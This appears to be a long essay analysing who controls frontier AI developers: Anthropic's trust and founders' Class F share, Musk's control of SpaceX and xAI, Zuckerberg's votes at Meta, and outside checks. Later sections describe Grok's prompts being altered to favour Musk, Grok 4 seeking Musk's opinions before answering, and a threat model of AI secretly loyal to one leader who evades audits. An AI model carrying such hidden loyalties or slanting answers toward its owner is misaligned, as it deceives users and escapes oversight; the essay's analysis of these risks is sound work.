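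The months since are more informative, because the trustees have had the right to elect four of seven directors and could have chosen people who would restore the promise. It had still not been restored in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of retreating from its commitments. The trustees may agree with the company. On Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic's position is that the whole industry has to slow down and that the company won't do so alone. A thoughtful trustee could accept this, since a pause by one company might only let a less careful one take the lead. Or the trustees may dislike the change but not think it worth a confrontation with the founders.

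Either explanation weakens the case that the trust makes Anthropic's promises dependable. Anthropic can now change a central safety commitment for competitive reasons, and the trust, which chooses most of its directors, either approves or lets the change stand. Amodei promised the UN Security Council that Anthropic would slow down when necessary, but whether it does will depend on his judgement and the board's.

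The trust may have had influence that outsiders can't see. Directors who know the trustees can replace them might drop a reckless plan before anyone writes it down. But OpenAI's safety committee could claim the same hidden influence, and its chair has also testified under oath that the committee twice asked for a model to be delayed. A trustee could likewise say how often the trustees had objected to something and what the company did about it, without revealing anything commercially sensitive.

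### Reasons to think the trust is powerless

The delays are the most concrete evidence for this criticism. Trustees who worried about losing control of a frontier AI developer would presumably have hurried to fill their seats on the board and the vacancies among themselves.

There are innocent explanations for the 17-month delay, though they would be more persuasive for a delay of a few months. Good directors are hard to find, especially if they can't have ties to competitors, and the trust might have regretted rushing an appointment. Anthropic was also a much smaller company in 2024, and the trustees may have been satisfied with the existing directors. None of these reasons explains why the trust allowed its appointees to fall back to half of the board just as the company prepared for the largest decision about its ownership.

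Critics also point to the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch concluded in 2024 that most of the power over the trust probably lay in this unpublished document. Critics were particularly concerned about a clause that allows the company and some long-standing shareholders to "enforce" the trust, because it sounded like a way for the people under supervision to control their supervisors.

The clause seems less sinister given how purpose trusts work. Ordinary trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for breaking the rules, but a purpose trust has none, so Delaware law allows the agreement to name someone else to sue. The LessWrong comment reports that an independent person gave the same explanation and said the clause applies only if the trust breaks its own rules, although the commenter hadn't verified this. Shareholders may still be able to sue trustees they think are neglecting their returns,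 but the public has no right to sue over safety.

Another unpublished document, a Voting Agreement that the charter says includes the trust, may matter as much. As loops points out, the agreement could require the trust to choose directors in a particular way. That is speculation, and the agreement might be routine. Anthropic could have settled the matter at any time by publishing both documents. It asks the public to regard the trust as a safeguard, so it should expect people to want to read the terms.

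Critics have found mostly favourable evidence about the trust in the documents they have been able to read. AI Lab Watch found no major problem in the 2024 charter, thought its protections were consistent with a sincere attempt to give the trust some independence, and called this a "small positive update". The power to elect four of seven directors is also substantial.

The trust has a real legal power, so "powerless" is too strong, but its members have used that power cautiously and have chosen mostly conventional business leaders. Hastings is the board's lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up its safety and risk committee. Such directors know how to run a large company and may be hard to intimidate, but they have less obvious reason than a safety researcher to hold back a profitable model.

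### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of doing too much

The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter make nearly the opposite criticism of mission guardians such as the trustees. They accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that guardians whom investors can't replace, and who gain nothing if the company does well, may also do something drastic that harms both the company and their own cause. They call this "double trouble", and their main evidence is Ben & Jerry's.

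Unilever took over Ben & Jerry's in 2000, and for about two decades it settled disagreements with the company's independent directors in private, according to EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the scholars' summary of their paper. That ended in July 2021, when the directors made an announcement about the Israeli licence because they considered sales there inconsistent with the company's social mission.

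Customers organised counter-boycotts, and several American states sold their investments in Unilever. An activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever sued each other. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The ice cream dispute probably wasn't the only cause of the loss or the resignation, because Unilever also made a widely criticised bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in this period.

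The effect on the licence is easier to establish. Before the announcement, the licensee depended on a contract that would eventually expire. Unilever's response in 2022 ended that dependence, so the directors had helped make permanent the sales they wanted to end. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, so the directors can no longer impose such costs on it.

The directors' announcement had made the existing arrangement too expensive for Unilever to keep. Unilever got out of the dispute through a permanent transfer, which the directors couldn't stop.

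With a permanent licence, the directors lost the chance to object again at renewal. Still, they may not have done their cause great harm, since the sales would have continued at least until the old licence expired even if they had stayed silent. They may also have valued a public protest for its own sake, even if it didn't work.

Fried and Reiter's second example is OpenAI in 2023. They argue that Altman's dismissal nearly wiped out the investors and may have made OpenAI less safe, because safety-minded people later left to start competitors. They count Mira Murati among those people, although she had opposed the dismissal. It is also hard to know who would have stayed if the board had done nothing. To the extent that the dismissal failed because of poor preparation, it supports choosing better guardians as much as giving them less power.

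Two failures out of three companies is a poor record, but the sample is small. The cases outsiders can study are mostly those that ended in a public fight. They would not know if an independent director had quietly talked a parent company out of a bad idea, and the two decades of private settlements at Ben & Jerry's may include some successes.

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely to have such a fight because it has what they call a "kill switch". They say a supermajority of shareholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect this threat to make the trustees careful, and if it doesn't, investors can get rid of them. Fortune (2026) reported their argument in June, shortly after Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing.

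The people who call the trust powerless object to the same provision. Trustees who avoid overreaching for fear of removal will also hesitate to act when they should. Suppose the trust's directors withhold a model because they think it could help somebody make a biological weapon. Investors would see the lost revenue immediately. If the directors were right, they would have prevented an attack, but nobody could prove it. Trustees under threat of removal would find it safer for themselves to allow the release, even if they thought the risk was real.

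How much each danger matters depends largely on who would suffer from a mistake. At an ice cream company, guardians who did too little would disappoint some campaigners, while guardians who did too much cost shareholders a fortune. At an AI company, doing too little could be the worse mistake. Anthropic argued in 2023 that AI may do enormous harm to people who have no contract with the company and no vote in it, and that ordinary corporate governance serves those people badly. By that argument, investors shouldn't have the last word on whether the trust went too far.

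Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic published its plans for the listing. If the founders and employees now hold the switch, investors can no longer rely on it to protect their money, and the trustees have to fear the founders and employees instead of the investors. If the trust dismissed Amodei, he would stay out only if at least some of his co-founders, or enough of the staff, refused to bring him back.

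## Anthropic's founders: seven people who share one deciding vote

If Anthropic's trust got Dario Amodei dismissed, his co-founders would have a large say in whether he came back. The seven founders, including Amodei, also decide nearly everything that Anthropic puts to its shareholders, through a single share created for the company's stock market listing in November 2026. Each founder has an equal say in how to vote that share, so the others can outvote Amodei.

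### How four people decide a shareholder vote

In its registration statement, Anthropic describes one share of Class F stock that has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no financial value. The share belongs to Founder LLC, a company the founders set up. Its members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

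The founders first vote among themselves, and the majority then directs the whole 50.1%. Any four who agree therefore control a majority of all votes, because the other three can't withdraw their share. If each founder could cast a seventh of the 50.1% independently, four of them would have only 28.6% of the votes and would need outside support.

Each founder also owns between 241 million and 245 million ordinary Class A shares, according to Financial Express. These reportedly give each founder about another 1.6% of the votes. The table assumes the founders vote these shares the same way they voted inside the LLC.

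| Who votes together | Class F share | Founders' own shares | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven founders | 50.1% | 11.2% | – | 61.3% |
| Any four founders | 50.1% | 6.4% | – | 56.5% |
| Three founders and every outside holder | – | 4.8% | 38.7% | 43.5% |
| Dario Amodei and every outside holder | – | 1.6% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

Four founders own only about 7% of the company, assuming it has roughly 13 billion shares. That share count follows from the offer price of $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

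Anthropic's founders don't lose voting power when the company sells new stock, because the Class F share has about 1.004 votes for each Class A vote, however many Class A shares exist. A founder with ordinary supervoting shares loses some voting power with each sale.

Popular AI reports that if a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes generally follow the way Class A holders vote. Six founders could tie on a yes-or-no question, but seven could tie only if someone abstained. In a tie, outside investors would decide, since they have nearly 78% of the Class A votes. Founders who dislike that prospect have a strong reason to compromise first.

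### What the founders decide and what the trust decides

The founders control three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the trust fills the other four. Before the listing, common shareholders elected the two Amodeis and preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi, according to loops. Under the listing plan, Class F and Class A shareholders elect the Amodeis and a third director, whom the company had not yet named in September, The Straits Times reports. The founders have most of those votes, so they gained control of a seat that outside investors used to fill.

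Neither the founders nor the trust's directors can ordinarily complete a merger or change the charter alone. The board has to approve the proposal before shareholders vote on it. If all seven seats are filled, the founders' three directors need support from at least one of the trust's four. The trust's directors could propose a sale by themselves, but four founders could vote it down.

None of this settles who decides whether to release a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, as saying he hadn't seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such questions. Without such a rule, the decision ordinarily stays with management, where the founders aren't equals. Amodei is the chief executive, and founders such as Brown, the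 chief compute officer, work in the company he runs.

Four of the other founders could vote Dario Amodei off the board, though he would still be chief executive. If they replaced all three founder-elected directors, the new directors could dismiss him with the support of just one of the trust's directors. If his sister sided with him, four of the remaining five founders would have to vote against him.

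They may also be able to protect the trust from him. Dissolving it requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the voting shareholders, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. If that is right, any one founder can block the dissolution, even though four founders are enough to decide almost everything else.

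Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model by a couple of months for more tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its rights. One reluctant founder would be a real obstacle to that. But the founder would have to hold out against six colleagues and probably much of the staff, while the delay might be costing all of them money.

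The trust may not be fully independent of the founders, who helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

### Protecting the mission, or protecting the founders

Anthropic's main argument for the Class F share is that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also points to costly choices it has made. According to The Straits Times, it restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and decided not to develop image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety.

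Anthropic made those choices before the Class F share existed, so they don't show that the founders needed it. But public shareholders might punish such choices if they could elect the board. The company warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares.

The other argument is about takeovers. Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands. According to UA.News, the prospectus warns that the structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger, remove directors through a shareholder vote, or gain control by offering to buy shares directly from their holders (a tender offer).

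The trust already provides most of this protection. A bidder who bought every Class A share still couldn't remove four of the directors, and those four could reject a merger. The Class F share adds control of the other three seats and the power to defeat any proposal that reaches a shareholder vote, including one that the trust's directors support. So it probably protects the founders from the trust as much as it protects Anthropic from a hostile buyer.

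If Founder LLC had only a veto over mergers and charter changes, a buyer still couldn't have forced a deal on Anthropic, and outside shareholders could have elected three independent directors. Even if those directors had pressed for faster growth, as Anthropic can argue they would have, they would have been a minority on a board where the trust chooses most of the members.

### Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee

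Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle board nominations. KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because it is a controlled company, and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an insider, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because its trustees, who are outsiders, choose most of its board.

The committee seat gives her limited power over who becomes a director, since the trust chooses four directors and the founders' votes decide the other three. Her combination of jobs matters more, because as president and board chair she both helps run Anthropic and leads the body that supervises its managers, the most important of whom is her brother.

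The Amodeis also have two of Founder LLC's seven votes. If the two siblings always voted together, they would need only two of the other five votes for a majority. If every other founder voted by tossing a coin, one founder voting alone would be on the winning side about 66% of the time, and a pair who always agreed would be on it about 81% of the time. Dario Amodei's vote formally counts the same as Olah's, but a dependable ally would give him more influence over the result.

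### Seven people who agree

*Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, a syndicated column NDTV published the week after the listing, argues that the founders will probably keep agreeing with their leader. Former employees told the columnist that colleagues found it hard to contradict the prevailing view of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. The column identifies the hazard as groupthink and concludes that seven people who reinforce one another's convictions could be as risky as one person who is certain they are right.

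These former employees are anonymous, and people who have left may be unusually critical. But the argument doesn't depend much on what they say. If each founder had a 70% chance of judging a difficult question correctly, and all seven judged independently, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. If they always agreed, they would be right 70% of the time, the same as one founder.

The founders' shared beliefs matter most on questions that are hardest to test. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The column criticizes Anthropic for arguing that rapid work on self-improving AI is the safe choice because less cautious developers would otherwise get there first. Anthropic's argument may be correct, but it is also convenient for seven people who would all profit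 from going faster, and no outsider can outvote them if it is wrong.

Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and the largest is less than 2% bigger than the smallest. Nearly equal stakes spare the founders the kind of argument about shares that OpenAI's founders had with Musk in 2017, and give them all about the same financial interest.

The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because each would still keep about $4 billion at the offer price, and a founder who cares about a cause may also want the donated shares to be worth as much as possible.

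Sharing one vote among seven founders is a better check on one founder's private interests than on a mistake they all make. In 2018 Musk wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. A founder of Anthropic who wanted something similar would have to persuade at least three others who had nothing to gain from it. Sharing the vote also protects Anthropic if one founder has a breakdown, or dies and leaves the shares to somebody unsuitable.

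Outsiders know little about how the founders handle disagreement. The Straits Times describes a core group that has stayed united since it started the company, and some of its members met more than a decade ago. They showed that they will break with leaders they disagree with when they left OpenAI in 2020 and then built a rival. But they left together, so their departure is little evidence of whether three or four of them would oppose Amodei.

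The founders may argue fiercely in private even if they appear united in public. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by reporting how often the seven split and by what margin, without naming who voted which way. A few four-to-three votes would be good evidence that the founders think for themselves. Several years of unanimous votes would be harder to interpret, since founders who think for themselves could still vote unanimously if they settled their disputes beforehand.

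### When founders leave

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Resignation is therefore a poor form of protest for Anthropic's founders, because a founder who resigns also gives up a vote. In 2017, by contrast, Musk told OpenAI's founders that the ability to leave was their greatest power.

If the seven founders split four to three and one of the three quits, the majority still wins, four to two. If one of the four quits instead, the LLC is tied and outside shareholders decide. Much also depends on who judges whether there is cause to remove a founder, because a majority free to make that judgment itself could expel its critics.

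As founders leave, it takes fewer people to direct the same 50.1%. The table assumes that a majority of the remaining members decides, that nobody replaces those who leave, and that both Amodeis stay and vote together.

| Founders left | Votes that direct the Class F share | Others the Amodeis need |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | none |
| 2 or fewer | the share starts to expire | – |

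The founders' control is therefore most concentrated just before it ends. With three founders left, two of them would decide every general shareholder vote, as Page and Brin can at Alphabet. Ending the Class F share when fewer than five founders remained would have avoided this.

The expiry rule also counts founders' successors, according to The Straits Times. If new people can keep replacing the founders, the share could last much longer than the founders' careers, and whoever picks the successors would have great power. Mowshowitz expects the share to expire only well after the "singularity", when Anthropic forecasts that AI will transform the world. If he is right, the current seven are likely to hold these votes through the period that matters most.

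When the number falls to two, a transition period begins before the Class F share ends. The employees' Class E shares end at the same time as the Class F share. Anthropic's board will then have three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director each year.

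A buyer with most of the Class A votes might then need three annual elections to fill all three shareholder-elected seats, if each group had one of those seats. The trust would still choose the other four. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The trust would at least be free of the founders' 50.1%, though its directors would still need shareholders to approve a merger or a new charter.

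### The listing and after

Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first trade was at $111.50, about a third above the offer price, but the shares later lost part of that gain.

Investors got very little voting power for their money. Anthropic sold about 980 million Class A shares. If a founder's stake of roughly 243 million shares carries 1.6% of the votes, the shares sold carry about 6.5%. Technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, paid another $26 billion for non-voting Class N shares, according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026). Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they couldn't change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote."

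The listing made it easier for small investors to sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Investors in a listed company can sue if together they hold at least $2 million of its shares, which is about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

Investors also have some practical power, because Anthropic will probably need more of their money. They can refuse to buy new shares, even though the founders can ignore how shareholders vote. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, and made an operating loss in the third quarter. Legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

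Employees are also exposed to the share price, since they hold an estimated $232 billion of equity. Those who aren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, while the founders have to wait up to 365 days. After that, each founder will have to weigh selling shares against keeping a vote in Founder LLC, because a founder who sells too many can lose that vote.

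## SpaceX, xAI and Meta: companies controlled by one person

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, became a frontier AI developer in February 2026, when it bought xAI, which Musk also controlled. Musk could sell every SpaceX share he has fully earned and still choose most of its board. At Anthropic, by contrast, a founder who sells too many shares can lose a vote among the founders. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Neither he nor Musk answers to a trust, a nonprofit parent or co-founders who can outvote him.

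### How Musk gets his votes

Before SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June 2026, Musk owned about 42% of it. The columnist Mukunda wrote in *Founder supremacy is eroding the discipline of corporate governance* that Musk would have 85% of the votes after the listing. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from fund overseers that put the figure at 79%.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Musk's voting power as 82.4%. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Musk had about 0.85 billion Class A shares and 5.22 billion Class B shares, which gave him 53 billion of the 64.3 billion votes. His voting power fell to about 82.3% after the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares (SpaceX, 2026). The 85% figure also counts 350 million shares that Musk has only an option to buy.

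About 1.3 billion of Musk's Class B shares are restricted, meaning he can vote them now but keeps them only if he meets certain conditions. In January 2026, SpaceX's board granted him a billion of these, which carry about 15.5% of all the votes. To keep the full billion, he has to raise the company's market value to a series of targets and establish a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants.

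The table uses the share counts in the prospectus and leaves out the options and the underwriters' extra shares. It assumes that each Class B share Musk sells becomes a one-vote share, as the charter ordinarily requires.

| Situation | Musk's part of the Class B votes | Musk's part of all votes | Directors he can elect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 91.6% | 82.4% | 8 of 8 |
| If SpaceX cancelled his restricted shares | 89.2% | 78.0% | 8 of 8 |
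| If he sold everything except his restricted shares | 73.2% | 44.8% | 5 of 8 |

In the last row, Musk still elects five directors because the charter lets Class B holders, voting separately, choose 51% of the board, rounded up. Once the temporary restrictions on sales end, he could sell all his other shares and still control SpaceX using only shares that he may never earn.

### Who can remove him

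Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. The fund overseers pointed out in their letter that he can lose his job only by voting against himself. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this rule "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

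A board's power to dismiss a controlling founder is weak, but it lets directors force a public confrontation, and a founder may back down to avoid one. SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk. They could still outvote him on a business decision, such as whether to release a model, but he could replace them all without calling a shareholder meeting. The charter lets shareholders with enough votes act by signing a written consent.

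According to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026), Musk said on a Tesla earnings call in July 2025 that he wanted to own more of the company, but not to have so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy". His reasoning is a good argument against SpaceX's charter.

SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors, meaning directors with no disqualifying ties to the company. The board nevertheless counts five of its eight directors as independent. SpaceX does use the exemption for its compensation and nominating committee, which includes Antonio Gracias, an investor whom the board doesn't count as independent. The exemption probably makes little difference, because Musk can remove even an independent director whenever he likes.

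Musk can also decide how long the arrangement lasts, because any charter amendment that changes the rights of Class B shares needs the approval of Class B holders. The shares keep their ten votes each if they pass to family members or certain trusts. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) points out that if Musk died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus doesn't name. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry in 2017, when Musk reportedly talked about his children controlling AGI.

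### What the move to Texas changes

According to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, Musk moved SpaceX from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware court cancelled his Tesla pay package, a decision that a higher court later overturned. Delaware allowed founders to have supervoting shares, but its courts also examined founder-controlled companies more closely. In TechCrunch's *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026), law professor Ann Lipton said of most cases at SpaceX, "There isn't going to be a lawsuit."

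Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX set the minimum at 3%, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Gracias is the only director besides Musk who has that much, through his firm's funds. Anthropic's shareholders need to own only $2 million of its shares to sue over its public benefit duties.

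Shareholders who own enough to sue must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. SpaceX's bylaws also rule out juries and class actions, and send most disputes to a specialised Texas court that opened in 2024. Courts may strike down some of these rules, although a federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company. SpaceX acknowledges that its position on federal securities claims is untested.

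Outside shareholders can't easily put a protest to a vote either. To get most proposals on the ballot, they must hold 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% of the votes combined, so they can't meet the second requirement without soliciting him.

Most of these lawsuits would be about money, but lawsuits also produce evidence. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's disputes in 2017 and 2023 comes from emails and testimony in Musk's case against the company. SpaceX's bylaws would make similar disclosures less likely, partly because they require anyone challenging an arbitration award to file court papers under seal as far as the law allows.

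### xAI's abandoned public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, committed to "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its performance each year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. MediaPost, which relays a CNBC report from the following year, notes that Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI at the time.

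Unlike OpenAI, xAI was never a charity, so it could drop its public purpose without having to satisfy an attorney general and without people noticing for months. This may have mattered little, since a benefit corporation's duties are hard to enforce, but the yearly outside assessment would have been useful once Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to cause problems.

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX the following February. SpaceX's prospectus describes both deals as transactions between companies under common control. In 2018 Musk had wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and his co-founders were able to refuse. Nobody at xAI or SpaceX seems to have had the votes to do the same.

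More deals of this kind are likely. SpaceX is already working with Tesla on projects called Macrohard and Terafab, and the two companies haven't settled who will own the intellectual property. SpaceX's charter allows Musk to run competing businesses and, in many cases, to offer them opportunities that SpaceX might have wanted. He can therefore move AI work from one of his companies to another, so he could easily avoid a safeguard that binds only one of them.

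### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of Meta's votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's filing on its May 2026 annual meeting, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, is consistent with this. Class B shares represented at the meeting, which have ten votes each, carried about 61% of all Meta's votes and 66% of the votes present.

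This makes opposition look smaller than it is. ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026) calculates that a human rights proposal in 2025 won more than 46% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg. If he cast 66% of all votes, and cast them against such a proposal, the official result would show less than 16% in favour. The proposal would fail by about two to one even if every other shareholder supported it.

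The best-documented AI decision to reach Zuckerberg was whether to train on pirated books. Court papers from a copyright lawsuit by authors, made public in January 2025, include an internal Meta memo about LibGen, an online library of pirated works. According to the memo, Meta's AI team had approval to train on LibGen after the question went up to "MZ". Some employees had objected to using pirated material. Meta defended the training as fair use, and the memo doesn't show how much Zuckerberg knew about the objections. A chief executive without extra voting power might have made the same decision, but would have had more reason to worry about the board's reaction.

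Zuckerberg's investment in the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds, shows more clearly how long a controlling founder can keep funding a project that is losing money. The division responsible had lost more than $83 billion by the end of 2025. Mukunda thinks a chief executive who had to justify his choices might have heard sooner that the technology wasn't ready. That is plausible, although conventional boards have approved expensive failures too.

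### What happened to Grok

Three episodes in 2025 raised the question of whether Musk's control of xAI had affected what Grok told its users.

In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted similar claims. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. It didn't name the person, but it promised to publish the instructions, review changes to them and monitor Grok around the clock.

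In July, Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that made the chatbot echo users' posts. Days later, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said that when users asked for the model's own view, the model looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the model's instructions.

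No public evidence shows that Musk ordered any of this. Employees trying to please him, or someone acting alone, could have made the February and May changes. Grok 4's searches may not have required a human decision, since a model with information about who owns it can infer whose opinion matters. That behavior would be harder to prevent than a bad order, which employees can refuse to carry out.

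These cases are also very different from a secret loyalty. Ordinary users discovered them quickly, partly because Grok replies in public on X. All the explanations came from xAI, and no body independent of Musk had the authority to investigate and publish its findings. SpaceX calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI model, built on our founder Elon Musk's mission", and Musk can settle any disagreement among staff about what counts as truth-seeking.

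### The case for founder control

According to Fortune (2026), founders usually defend supervoting shares as a way to pursue a long-term vision and to protect themselves from activist investors who want quick returns. Google's founders made this argument when they listed their company in 2004. Even Mukunda, a strong critic of Musk's arrangement, thinks they were right that markets had become too focused on the short term. The same protection would help a founder who wanted to delay a model for safety reasons.

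Conventional boards sometimes fail too. Whitehead notes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper.

A founder can also act fast. SpaceX says xAI brought the first cluster of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days, compared with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt project. The comparison overstates xAI's speed, because xAI reused an existing factory while the typical project starts on empty land, but 122 days is still very quick. A founder who can order the shutdown of a dangerous system without consulting anyone could also save days in an emergency, provided he recognises it.

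The last argument for one-person control is that everyone knows whom to hold responsible. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, employees and investors couldn't easily tell who was in charge or why, whereas at SpaceX, Musk is clearly in charge. But knowing whom to hold responsible helps only if someone can act on it, and SpaceX's shareholders can't replace Musk.

Bebchuk and Kastiel address investors who believe that nobody could run SpaceX better than Musk. They give four reasons why such investors should still worry:

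- Musk could take an unfair part of the company's value for himself, for instance through deals with his other businesses.
- He may not be a good leader at 74 or 84, even if he is at 54.
- He could sell most of his stake, which would weaken his reason to care about the company's success while leaving him in control.
- He could give SpaceX too little attention, as they think he did at Tesla while he was buying Twitter and later leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

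An unfair division of profits mostly hurts other shareholders, but a leader's decline or inattention could also hurt the public, because the leader might miss a warning about a dangerous model. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders wanted to tie Musk's control to the hours he worked, for much the same reason. SpaceX's charter doesn't require him to work a minimum number of hours, and he also runs Tesla, Neuralink and The Boring Company.

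### Supervoting shares and the public

According to Mukunda, 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had share classes with different voting rights, as did almost half of the technology companies. In 1980 the overall figure was below 2%. These percentages include companies of every size, and having two share classes doesn't always give one person a majority of the votes.

Mukunda reports Bebchuk's finding that any initial advantage of such structures fades over time. This makes sense if a founder's vision is most valuable while a company is young. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, also believes that unequal voting rights reduce a company's value in the long run. In its June letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) asked for supervoting rights to end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders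 votes to extend them. A growing proportion of companies with two classes of stock have adopted a time limit, but SpaceX has none. A seven-year limit would have ended Musk's extra votes in 2033.

SpaceX doesn't fit the usual pattern neatly, because it was already 24 years old when it listed, while xAI was about three. Companies also choose their own share structures, and founders with unusually promising businesses can demand better terms from investors. Some of the early advantage may therefore come from the quality of the businesses rather than from the founders' votes.

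None of this measures danger to the public, because a company's share price reflects what investors expect to earn. Meta's shareholders bore the cost of the metaverse, but a recklessly released AI model could help someone carry out an attack that also harms people who own no shares. A founder could make shareholders rich by releasing a model too early, or disappoint them by sensibly holding it back.

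The financial research may still be relevant to safety, depending on why the advantage fades. It has little bearing on safety if the main problem is that founders take too much money for themselves. But if they stop hearing criticism because nobody can remove them, they are likely to make worse decisions about dangerous models as well. Researchers could look for this directly by comparing developers controlled by one person with other AI developers on how often they delay releases after bad test results, or how quickly they disclose accidents. With only a few frontier developers to compare, though, a difference could easily come from the personalities of the people in charge.

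## Checks from outside the company

Nobody inside SpaceX can outvote Elon Musk, so any check on him has to come from outside the company. Outside checks limit what the person in control can do with an AI system, or make it harder to misuse one in secret, without changing who holds the votes. Most of the checks that began in 2026 depend on the consent of the companies they are meant to restrain.

### Rules, audits and shared access

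Forethought, whose report describes how a company head might use AI to seize power, proposes remedies for each danger it identifies. The table pairs each remedy with the danger it would reduce most.

| Remedy | Danger | What a determined company head could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against misuse that AI systems follow whoever gives the order | An AI workforce that obeys one leader | Have the next version trained without the rules |
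| Audits for hidden loyalties | A system secretly loyal to one person | Withhold the training data, or alter the model after the audit |
| Sharing capabilities with several parties | Exclusive access to powerful AI | Share an older model and keep quiet about the newest |

Developers describe how their models should behave in a document called a model spec, and train the models to follow it. Forethought wants these specs to require models to obey the law. Building a secret loyalty into a model may be legal, so Forethought also wants the specs to forbid models from helping anyone, even an executive, to do so or to bypass security.

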